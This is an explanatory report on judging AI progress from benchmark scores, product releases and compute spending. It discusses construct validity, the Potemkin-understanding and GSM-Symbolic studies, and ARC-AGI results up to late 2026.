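# Judging AI progress from benchmark scores, product releases and compute spending

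## What is being judged, and the evidence available

Judging AI progress means estimating how capable the best AI systems are at a given date and how fast that capability is changing. Few people outside the companies that build these systems can inspect them closely, so most observers infer where the technology stands and where it is heading from published test results, product releases and spending on computing.

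Legislators now have a practical need for such a view. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an outline of possible US legislation on the most advanced AI. He wants the government to have authority to halt work on a model that has become too powerful to contain easily (The Business Times, *‘Beyond our control’*). He also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before "significantly more capable" models help to improve later ones (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*). An official would have to judge how capable a model is to halt it, and how much more capable it is than its predecessors to impose the wait, which is harder. European law raises a similar problem, because the EU AI Act calls for risk assessments based on "appropriate technical tools and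 benchmarks", as *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) points out.

### Models, benchmarks and scores

Most of the systems being judged are language models, which are programs that take in text, and often images or files, and produce a continuation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers start with a very large network of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer uses an enormous quantity of text to adjust those numbers so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Later rounds of training reward the model for helpful replies and for correct solutions, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Developers usually call a model an agent once they connect it to tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and let it work through many steps.

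In this report, capability means what a model can do across a range of tasks. Testers infer it from a model's answers to particular questions because they cannot observe it directly. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, so the set of frontier models changes every few months.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers give to many models to compare them. For example, AA-AnalystAgent, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, consists of questions about real spreadsheets and reports. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a task in which the model must use expenditure reports from California's Medicaid programme, which provides public health insurance for people on low incomes, to calculate how much the programme spent on medical transport. The model has to find the right tables, decide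 which lines count as medical transport and add them up.

A benchmark score depends on the tasks and the scoring rule, so a reader needs to know both to interpret it. According to OpenAI, its model GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the AA-AnalystAgent questions correctly on all five independent attempts. A model that answers every question correctly nine times in ten would score about 90% if single attempts counted, but about 59% (0.9 to the fifth power) if all five had to be correct. Among the other benchmarks in the same announcement, Agents' Last Exam, a set of multi-step professional assignments, has a measure that gives partial credit. On the main measure of Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark, a submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero.

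Measures of progress need not involve tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had suggested tracking perplexity, a number that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Perplexity is closely related to what training optimises, but only distantly related to anything a customer or regulator wants done.

### Three kinds of public evidence

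Benchmark results are the most direct public evidence about capability, but each result covers only the answers that one model gave to one set of tasks, inside one harness (the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and instructions) and at one effort setting (how much computation the model may spend on each task). On Agents' Last Exam, for example, OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra at its "xhigh" setting with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum, as IBTimes UK noted. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had taken over.

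A product release is a company's decision to make a model available, and outsiders can observe its date, price and terms of use. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for instance, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% below the prices of GPT-6 Astra. The rest of such an announcement is the seller's own account of the product. Releases also reflect choices that have little to do with what a company can build, so someone who dates progress by what is on sale will miss the models and capabilities a company holds back. OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of an intermediate model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. It also restricts the most dangerous capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of vetted users, according to Business Standard's *GPT-6 Astra revives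 AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

Compute spending, the money companies put into chips, data centres and electricity, is an input to AI development. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Companies use that capacity to train new models and to run existing ones for customers, and they commit to buying it before they know what it will yield. Spending is good evidence of what investors and managers expect, but only indirect evidence of what models can do.

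AI companies hold better evidence but release little of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually close access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up AI research at that company. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for them, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Even this access did not settle the question, because much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

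### From a score to a forecast

Arguments about the future of AI often begin with a test result and end with a date. Between the two lie several separate claims, which the spreadsheet example can illustrate:

1. Score: the model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts.
2. Ability on the tested tasks: the model can find and combine figures in files of this sort.
3. General capability: the model is good at analytical work, or at intellectual work broadly.
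4. Rate of progress: models are getting better at such work at a speed that someone can measure.
5. Forecast: if that speed holds, models will do most of this work by a certain year.

People tend to skip the middle steps in public debate. METR publishes a widely shared chart of the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people circulate screenshots of it with the implication that models may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Each step needs its own support, and the doubts add up. If each of the four inferences has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole argument has about a 41% chance of holding. The forecast could still come true for some other reason.

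A score can misrepresent a model's ability on the tested tasks because it depends on the test conditions as well as on the model. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, places a model in a game-like environment where it must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under ARC Prize's standard conditions and 99.9% in a set-up that let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next. Business Standard noted that the model itself was the same in both cases. Which figure to quote depends on whether the reader wants a like-for-like comparison between companies or an estimate of what the model can do with good software around it.

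A model can also do well on the tested tasks without being capable in general, because the tasks may be a poor sample of the work that people care about. ARC Prize, which makes ARC-AGI-3, said that a near-perfect score on it does not prove general intelligence, since its puzzles are closed and deterministic. The problem extends well beyond puzzles, because tasks with checkable answers are the easiest for testers to score and for developers to train models on. When METR updated its time horizon chart in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), it added work that calls for judgment. One task was to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On checkable tasks,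 the exponential trend continued. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for the ability that a benchmark's makers claim to measure. It is often weak. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that roughly half test abstract qualities such as "reasoning" without a clear and uncontested definition.

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims about the speed of AI progress need an interval scale, on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. He argues that AI capability has no such scale. Suppose one model raises the record on a benchmark from 20% to 40%, and its successor raises it from 40% to 60%. The gains are equal in percentage points, but the successor made the larger advance if the remaining tasks were much harder, which the percentages alone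 can't show. Lewis's objection still allows models to be ranked, since ranking requires only an order. It applies most strongly to claims that capability has "doubled" or that progress is "accelerating". Epoch AI has tried to address the problem with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses many benchmarks to estimate a single score for each model. In theory, a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the index.

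Even a well-measured rate may not continue, and forecasters have trouble checking whether it will. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast benchmark scores for the AI systems of 2035, because nobody has yet built tests hard enough to challenge them. METR's measure partly avoids this problem by expressing difficulty in human working time, which has no upper limit, but someone must still build and time the longer tasks. There is also a dispute over whether the extrapolated trend is already wrong. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that between June and October 2026 AI agents at OpenAI improved on real internal tasks far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Forecasters had even less evidence before measured trends existed, and relied largely on expert opinion and analogy.

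### Level, rate and effect

People who disagree about AI progress are often answering different questions. One is asking how capable the best model is now (the level), another how fast capability is growing (the rate), and a third what AI is doing to jobs, research or security (the effect).

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The previous high was 169, for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Epoch AI estimates that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models that reason at length before they answer. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by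 The Information that the longest time horizons have reached about a working week and are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

AI capabilities can improve quickly while still being modest. When METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), it judged that capabilities were increasing very rapidly "in some sense", yet the models of the day could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance. It added that the connection with real-world impact was unclear. An AI system's clumsy mistakes are therefore evidence of how capable it is now, but they don't by themselves show how fast AI is improving.

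AI's effects depend on price, reliability and people's willingness to change how they work, as well as on capability, so they can grow even when capability does not. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Sol, its cheaper model, comes within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on one coding benchmark at about a fifth of the cost. A saving of that size could bring in customers even if no frontier model improved. Capability can also rise without making a model more useful. Mowshowitz judged Astra to be more intelligent than its predecessors but a step back in many forms of usefulness, and he kept working mostly with an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5. This is one user's opinion, but benchmark records and changes in how people work still need separate evidence.

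AI research is the field where AI's effects could change the rate of AI progress, because models that speed up research may bring forward the next models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI judges that humans remain central to the work.

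## Checking that a benchmark measures what the claim says

The first step in judging whether a score supports a claim is to write the claim down. Suppose a model correctly answers 28 of the 30 questions in one year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) papers. Secondary-school students take this competition without calculators and give each answer as a whole number. People might cite the score as evidence that the model will do well on next year's papers, that it can handle the calculations in an engineering office, that it is good at mathematics, or that it can reason. A headline such as "AI masters maths" could mean any of these claims, which go beyond the 30 questions to very different degrees.

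A usable claim specifies the model, its harness, the kind of task, the conditions, and whether the claim is about a level of performance or only a ranking of models. A tester could refute "Without tools, this model solves at least nine in ten new AIME problems", but "This model is good at maths" is much harder to refute because its defenders can keep changing what they mean by maths.

### Origins in psychological testing

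Construct validity is an idea from psychology. In 1927 Kelley described the problem of validity as whether a test "really measures what it purports to measure", according to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*. Psychologists of that period usually judged this by comparing test scores with an outside result, which they called a criterion. For example, an employer who gave applicants a test with wooden blocks could later check whether the high scorers had become the better workers.

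This method doesn't work for qualities such as anxiety, because no outside result is an accepted measure of how anxious a person is. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Cronbach and Meehl proposed another way to check tests of such qualities. They used "construct" for an attribute that psychologists assume exists and affects how people perform on a test. In their account, a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that link it to other constructs and to things people can observe. They called this a nomological network, which Trochim's *The Nomological Network* translates as "lawful network". Researchers use the network to predict how test scores should relate to other measures, then collect data to check the predictions.

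Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together along a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition, since ambitious students care more about failing. Other results in the example help to decide between the two. The scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of the students' tenseness, at 0.55 with the loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shocks, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. They hardly correlate with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

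A prediction from the network can fail for three reasons. Suppose scores on a "reasoning" benchmark do not predict which models find the most errors in legal contracts. The benchmark may not measure reasoning, reasoning may matter less for contract review than people assumed, or the contract study may have been poorly designed. The failure alone does not show which explanation is right, so researchers need new data before they reject or defend the benchmark.

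Construct validity is also a matter of degree, and Cronbach and Meehl showed how to put rough limits on it. Suppose a test is meant to measure creativity, defined as something independent of knowledge. If the test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, at least 16% of the reliable variation in its scores (0.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. If it also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that partly reflects creativity, 36% is a tentative lower limit on the share that reflects creativity. The true share probably lies between 36% and 84%, which is a wide range but more informative than just calling the test "valid".

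The same article states that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) develops this idea into a general method. It treats validity as a property of a proposed interpretation or use of scores, not of the test itself, and requires more support for more ambitious claims. A benchmark's validity can therefore be judged only in relation to a specific claim, since the same benchmark can be excellent evidence for one claim and almost worthless for another.

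In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects that this way of speaking uses one word for two incompatible concerns, the meaning of a score and the justification for using it. Separating them is helpful for AI. A score might show convincingly that a model can diagnose illnesses from written case notes, but a hospital could still have good reasons not to use the model, such as its price or the harm from its rare errors.

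### Content, convergent, discriminant and predictive validity

A benchmark has content validity for a given claim if its tasks are a fair sample of everything the claim covers. Its makers should define the whole range of relevant tasks and then sample from it systematically. Practical aims can distort the sample, as happened with ImageNet, a benchmark in which a program must name the object in a photograph. ImageNet's makers first chose 1,000 classes at random from more than 5,000. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), they later changed the selection to include 90 breeds of dog because breeds are hard to tell apart. This made the test harder, but it also gave dogs far more weight than they have in most people's idea of recognising objects.

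Convergent validity requires that different measures of the same ability agree. If two teams independently write benchmarks for continuing number sequences, models that do well on one should do well on the other. Agreement is more convincing when the two tests differ in format and source, since similar tests may share the same flaws. The evidence for ImageNet is good. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a comparison by Kornblith and colleagues in which 16 image classifiers ranked almost the same on other image-recognition tasks as on ImageNet.

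A score should also be unrelated to abilities that the claim leaves out, a property called discriminant validity. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require answers in a structured format such as JSON. On such a benchmark, a model that reasons correctly but misplaces a bracket may get no credit, so the "reasoning" score partly measures formatting. Testers can check for this by testing formatting separately and by letting models retry answers that fail only on format. Correlations between benchmarks are harder to interpret because newer and larger models tend to score higher on almost everything, so scores on two benchmarks can rise together even if they measure different abilities. Researchers try to separate the shared part from the rest using factor models, which estimate what many scores have in common.

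Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a later result that people care about. Suppose an accounting firm picks a model to fill in tax forms because it scored high on a reasoning benchmark. The firm assumes that models with higher reasoning scores make fewer mistakes on tax forms, which it could check by giving several models the same forms. A benchmark can pass this check without resembling the job, as the employer's wooden blocks did. The most direct evidence of predictive validity comes from workplaces, but it is also the most expensive to collect.

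### How benchmark makers support their claims

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark makers supply evidence of validity. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189. A language model removed those that were clearly off topic, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers read these and kept 445. For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded what the makers wanted to measure, which tasks they chose, how they scored the answers and what they concluded.

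Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. So only about 41% of the articles had a definition that experts widely accept (78.2% multiplied by the remaining 52.2%). Without such a definition, a benchmark for "harmlessness" may satisfy its makers but not measure what a reader understands by the word.

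Many makers also chose their tasks for convenience. In 12.3% of cases they relied entirely on material that was easy to obtain, and in another 27.0% they did so in part. They used any random sampling in only 17.1% of cases, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Of the articles, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most cases a reader could not tell whether a small lead was due to chance.

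Slightly more than half of the articles (53.4%) offered some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to. Bean and colleagues accepted weak evidence, such as authors' suggestions that their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. Fewer articles compared their benchmark with others on a similar subject (35.2%) or with a more realistic setting (31.2%).

These figures are approximate because they depend on the reviewers' judgment. Two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 articles, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to agreeing on about 76% of articles. This moderate agreement is enough to show that the weaknesses are common, but too low for differences of a few percentage points to mean much.

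The review also covers only conference papers and stops at 2024. It leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review and the agent benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 that now appear in most product announcements. These newer benchmarks may be better or worse. A benchmark can also be sound even if its makers never explained why, so the review is stronger evidence about missing justification than about how many benchmarks are misleading.

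### Two recent proposals

Philosophers of science have started to adapt validity theory to machine learning. Freiesleben and Zezulka, building on Kane's approach, ask researchers to state the conclusion they want to draw, list the conditions under which it would follow from the score, gather evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. They write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurements M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, imply the inference I. Most arguments about benchmarks go wrong in the assumptions, because people often leave them unstated.

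The inference from a benchmark score to a broad claim can be divided into smaller inferences. Generalisation is the inference from the test questions to new questions of the same kind. It is safe if the model has had no access to the test questions, they are a random sample of their kind and there are enough of them. Extrapolation extends the result to other benchmarks for the same task. Conceptualisation is the inference from benchmarks to the task as people understand it, such as "image classification". It requires that the questions and the scoring rule represent that task well.

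Between 2010 and 2015, the lowest reported error rate on ImageNet fell from 28.2% to 3.57%, and many researchers took this as progress in image classification generally. Recht and colleagues later rebuilt the test with new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. Other image datasets produced a similar pattern.

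The scoring rule was also flawed. A program could give five labels for each photograph and was marked correct if any of them matched. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" would earn full credit. About a fifth of the images could also reasonably have had more than one label. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better at classifying images, but not about how often a model will be right outside the benchmark. That is useful for tracking progress, but their evidence concerns image classifiers, and rankings of language models may not be as stable.

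Their other case concerns low scores. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models that used survey data on families to predict how children would fare at age 15. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score was 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. These low scores may reflect limits in the data rather than any inherent unpredictability in people's lives. The dataset had 12,942 variables for only 4,242 families, and later interviews showed that the survey had missed important facts, such as one child's support network outside the immediate family. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore accept only that predictions from the data usually available are likely to be poor. Similarly, anyone who cites a low benchmark score as proof of what AI cannot do must first rule out a poor harness, missing information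 and faulty questions.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that words such as "reasoning" need more theory than Kane's approach provides. It helps researchers check an inference, but in Freiesleben's view it gives them little help in deciding what reasoning is. He prefers Cronbach and Meehl's network, and proposes that researchers draw it up before writing any questions.

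His example uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading account of human mental abilities. The theory puts narrow tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory in the middle, and a general factor at the top. To measure reasoning, researchers would build and check a separate benchmark for each narrow task, then combine the scores with suitable weights. They would then test whether the combined score behaves as the theory predicts. For instance, it should rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. If it doesn't, Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks before the theory, because methods for designing benchmarks are still immature.

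The psychologist Denny Borsboom sets a stricter standard, under which an ability must exist and cause the scores. He argues that correlations, however large, are not enough. Freiesleben replies that if such causes exist, they will produce correlations, so there is reason to doubt a benchmark that lacks the expected ones under either standard. Freiesleben also thinks the causal standard is currently too demanding for language models, because researchers who study their internal workings have mainly explained narrow behaviours such as addition.

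The two proposals suit different claims. Freiesleben and Zezulka's list of conditions is enough for a claim about performance on new exam questions or invoices, and a theory of reasoning would add little. A claim that a model "can reason" needs something like a network, because otherwise each side in a dispute can use its own definition of reasoning. But nobody yet has a well-tested network for language models.

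### Whether methods built for people suit models

Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as an attribute "of people", and human exams rely on a lot of background knowledge about people. A student who can solve hard competition problems can almost certainly multiply large numbers, follow written instructions and remember a question from one minute to the next, so examiners don't need to test these abilities. They do need to test them in a language model, because it may have one ability without the others that usually accompany it in people. For example, Freiesleben notes that some studies suggest language models can score very highly on reasoning and very low on working memory.

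A model's training text may also include the questions and answers of well-known human tests, so a correct answer may come from memory. Small changes of wording can affect a model's answer, but human exams rarely repeat a question in several wordings. Bean and colleagues recommend including such variations in benchmarks. Freiesleben and Zezulka agree with other researchers that nobody should simply give models tests designed for humans and interpret the scores as they would a person's.

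The reasoning behind the methods applies to AI better than the tests themselves do. Cronbach and Meehl explain that if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the test score, the test still measures something about intellectual ability, but it has poor validity for that purpose if only the score improves. Similarly, when a developer trains a model heavily on competition mathematics, it matters whether the model also gets better at mathematics that looks different. Looking at errors is as useful for models as for people. When students fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, their low scores partly reflect their reading.

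Rich networks are more practical to build for models than for people, because researchers can fairly easily run the same models on another benchmark, while psychologists struggle to get the same people to take dozens of tests. However, the number of models is small, and many of them share training data and methods or come from the same company. A correlation across 30 models may therefore rest on far fewer than 30 independent cases.

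Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to use nomological networks to quantify validity, so the validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown. AI researchers can borrow a good validation method from psychology, but they cannot assume that existing psychological tests have passed it.

### A worked case: mathematics without a calculator

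The AIME score from the start of this section can now be set against specific claims.

| Claim about the model | Support from 28 correct answers out of 30 | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| It will solve most new AIME problems | Good, if the questions were new to it | Results on more papers |
| It will solve similar problems with large or awkward numbers | Weak | The same problems with different numbers |
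| It is good at mathematics | Partial | Proofs, statistics, modelling and longer problems |
| It reasons well in general | Weak | Reasoning tests in other subjects, with the expected pattern of results |
| An engineering firm should use it for calculations | Very weak | A trial on the firm's own work, and the cost of errors |

The claim about awkward numbers is the easiest to overlook. Bean and colleagues point out that calculator-free exams use numbers that are manageable by hand, so a benchmark that reuses the exam questions contains almost no difficult arithmetic. This hardly matters for students, because the exam is meant to test mathematical ideas. But someone who uses the score to predict a model's performance on engineering data is relying on an ability that the exam was designed not to test. Bean and colleagues wrote in 2025 that language models struggle with larger numbers. Newer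 models may not, but we can't tell from an AIME score. A tester could replace the numbers in each problem with less convenient ones, work out the new answers and compare the two scores.

The harness also affects what the score measures. If it lets the model run code, the model can leave the arithmetic to a computer, and the score then measures the model and the tool together. The makers of GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, gave their own model a calculator to handle the arithmetic. Bean and colleagues suggest a fairer method, in which the model answers with a mathematical expression and the scoring program calculates its value. Every model then gets the same help with arithmetic, and the score depends more on setting up the problem correctly.

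Being "good at mathematics" covers more than the AIME exam measures. Each problem has a known answer that is a single whole number, and the scorer checks only that number, so a model can get full marks with a faulty argument. This is one reason researchers have separate tests of understanding. The exam also leaves out proofs, which make up much of a mathematician's work, and deciding which problem to solve, which applied mathematicians must often do. Bean and colleagues similarly find GSM8K generally valid for measuring performance on school-level mathematics questions, but argue that its makers should have said more about how far the results apply to logical reasoning.

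Supporting the claim about reasoning requires saying which other results it predicts. A model that reasons well should also do well on logic puzzles, planning problems and legal arguments that contain no mathematics, however the questions are worded. Good results on all of these, together with the AIME score, would make a much stronger case for the claim. If the model did well only on mathematics, the evidence would still support the narrower claim.

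The engineering firm also has to decide whether to use the model. Even if the model got 93% of the firm's own calculations right, the firm would need to know whether its engineers could catch the other 7%, and how serious a missed error would be.

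## Judging whether right answers show understanding

A student who answers 28 of 30 AIME questions correctly almost certainly understands the algebra and geometry behind them. Many people reason that because a person who passes a test like this understands the subject, a model that passes it does too.

An exam covers only a tiny part of its subject, but it works for people because they misunderstand things in a small number of regular ways. Someone who believes the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions reveal the mistake. Applying this reasoning to a model assumes that models fail in the same ways as people. If a model can go wrong in a way no person would, an exam designed to catch human mistakes may miss it.

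### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) states this assumption precisely. Let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as the haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that labels each text in X as valid (1) or invalid (0). Only one interpretation, f\*, is correct. Let H be the set of interpretations that people can hold, including mistaken ones. A keystone is a minimal set of examples S such that any interpretation in H that agrees with f\* on all of S is f\* itself. A person who gets the keystone right must therefore have understood the concept.

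Let L be the set of interpretations that language models can hold. A model has Potemkin understanding (named after the sham villages of Russian legend) if it agrees with f\* on every example in S but differs from it elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues show that keystones are a valid test for models if L = H. That condition is stricter than necessary, because keystones are also valid if models have only some of the misunderstandings people have, so that L is a part of H. But if L contains even one interpretation that matches f\* on S and differs from it elsewhere, passing the test no longer proves understanding.

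The argument does not affect narrow uses of a score, such as predicting results on more questions from the same source. The assumption matters when someone infers from exam answers that a model can do everything else a person could do with the concept.

The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for Potemkin understanding of 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models first had to define each concept, and 94.2% of their definitions were correct. They then had to decide whether examples fitted the concept, write examples under set constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not follow it, and then correctly judged that its own words did not rhyme.

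After defining a concept correctly, the models still failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.55 for deciding whether an example fitted the concept, but on their scale 1 means no better than guessing. A guesser would be wrong half the time, so 0.55 means the models were wrong in about 27.5% of cases.

A further experiment tested whether the models held one consistent but mistaken idea or several conflicting ones. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged its own text in a separate conversation. Average inconsistency was 0.22 on the same kind of scale, so the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o did so about 32% of the time. In an automated version, models answered exam questions, wrote related questions, answered those and graded the answers. They disagreed with themselves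 in about 31% of cases. The researchers treat this as a lower bound, because a model can also make a mistake and miss it when grading.

These rates probably overstate how much the models misunderstood. People who can define a slant rhyme sometimes write a bad one. Mancoridis and colleagues relied on examples of errors that they thought no person would make, but didn't report how people scored on the same tasks. Reciting a definition is also weak evidence of understanding, even in a student. The researchers recognised this and ran a simulation that credited a model with passing the keystone only if it also classified several examples correctly. This helped only modestly, but their standard was severe because the model then had to get ten more examples right. A model that is right 95% of the time would do that in only about 60% of cases (0.95 to the tenth power).

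All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Inferring understanding from any model's exam result still requires some reason to think that its mistakes resemble human ones.

### Changing names, numbers and irrelevant details

Testers can also look for failures that people would not make by changing a question in ways that should not matter, such as swapping the names, altering the numbers or adding an irrelevant detail. A model's score should hardly change if it has learned the method, but should fall if it has matched the question to a similar one in its training text.

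The best-known example is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), in which Mirzadeh and colleagues turned questions from GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, into templates with changeable names and numbers. In one variant, they added a remark that was irrelevant to the answer. In one question, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, yet some models subtracted the five small ones. Such remarks reduced accuracy by up to 65%.

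In 2024 this was good evidence that many models relied on the surface form of a question. It is now a historical result, because the leading models reason at length before answering and most of the models tested then did not. Early reasoning models had mixed results in the Potemkin experiments. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted themselves about their own examples, with inconsistency scores of 0.03 and 0.04, but o3-mini did slightly worse than the average model in the automated exam test.

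A claim that a 2026 model fails when the numbers in a question change therefore needs results from that model. The test is easy to run, but a fall in the score has several possible causes. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder. An added remark can make a question ambiguous, because exam takers learn to expect every detail to matter. Testers can separate these causes by also giving the altered questions to people, and by checking whether the model still fails on the new numbers when it has a calculator.

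### Skill and the efficiency of learning

A model that passes every altered version of a question has shown only that it is skilled at that kind of question. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill is the wrong thing to measure. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it has had. Two people may speak Spanish equally well, but if one took 300 hours of lessons and the other took 3,000, the first learned far more efficiently. A developer can raise a model's skill with more training data, so a high score on a familiar kind of task is weak evidence of how the model would perform on an unfamiliar one.

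Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure this efficiency. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one "before" and one "after". The solver must work out the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new grid. The rules vary from puzzle to puzzle and rely on ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry, so knowing facts gives little advantage. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder puzzles, many of which combine several rules. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with the game-like environments described earlier, and a model scores well only if it finishes them in about as few actions as people need.

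On ARC-AGI-2, the best score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. According to ARC Prize, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.50% at the benchmark's release in March 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July. GPT-6 Astra's two scores in September were both higher.

It is less clear that the models became more efficient learners by the same amount. The tests record only whether a model solves the puzzles, and a high score is evidence of efficient learning only if the model has had little practice with similar ones. Keeping the test puzzles secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still generate as many grid puzzles as they like and train the model on them. In Chollet's terms, part of the gain may be skill that came from such training.

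In July 2026, the record was 92.5% on the grids and about 30% on the games, which fits this suspicion but does not prove it. Some of the ability behind the grid score may have been specific to grids, or the games may be harder. The quick rise from 0.50% on the games counts against treating the first ARC-AGI-3 scores as proof that language models cannot adapt to new situations. To show how efficiently models learn, developers would also have to disclose how much similar material each model had trained on.

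### Proofs without an answer key

Sceptics have repeatedly named a task that they said models could not do because they lacked understanding, and models have done it soon afterwards. ARC-AGI-2 went from almost unsolved to almost solved in 14 months. In August 2026 Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude could not prove the Riemann hypothesis, although it had made progress on a related question. The report was accurate, but in November an Anthropic mathematician released a proof he had found with Claude.

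Sceptics who dismiss a test as poor after an AI system beats it are sometimes right, as the possibility of practice on ARC-AGI puzzles suggests. But unless they can say in advance which result would count as understanding, no result can be evidence either way.

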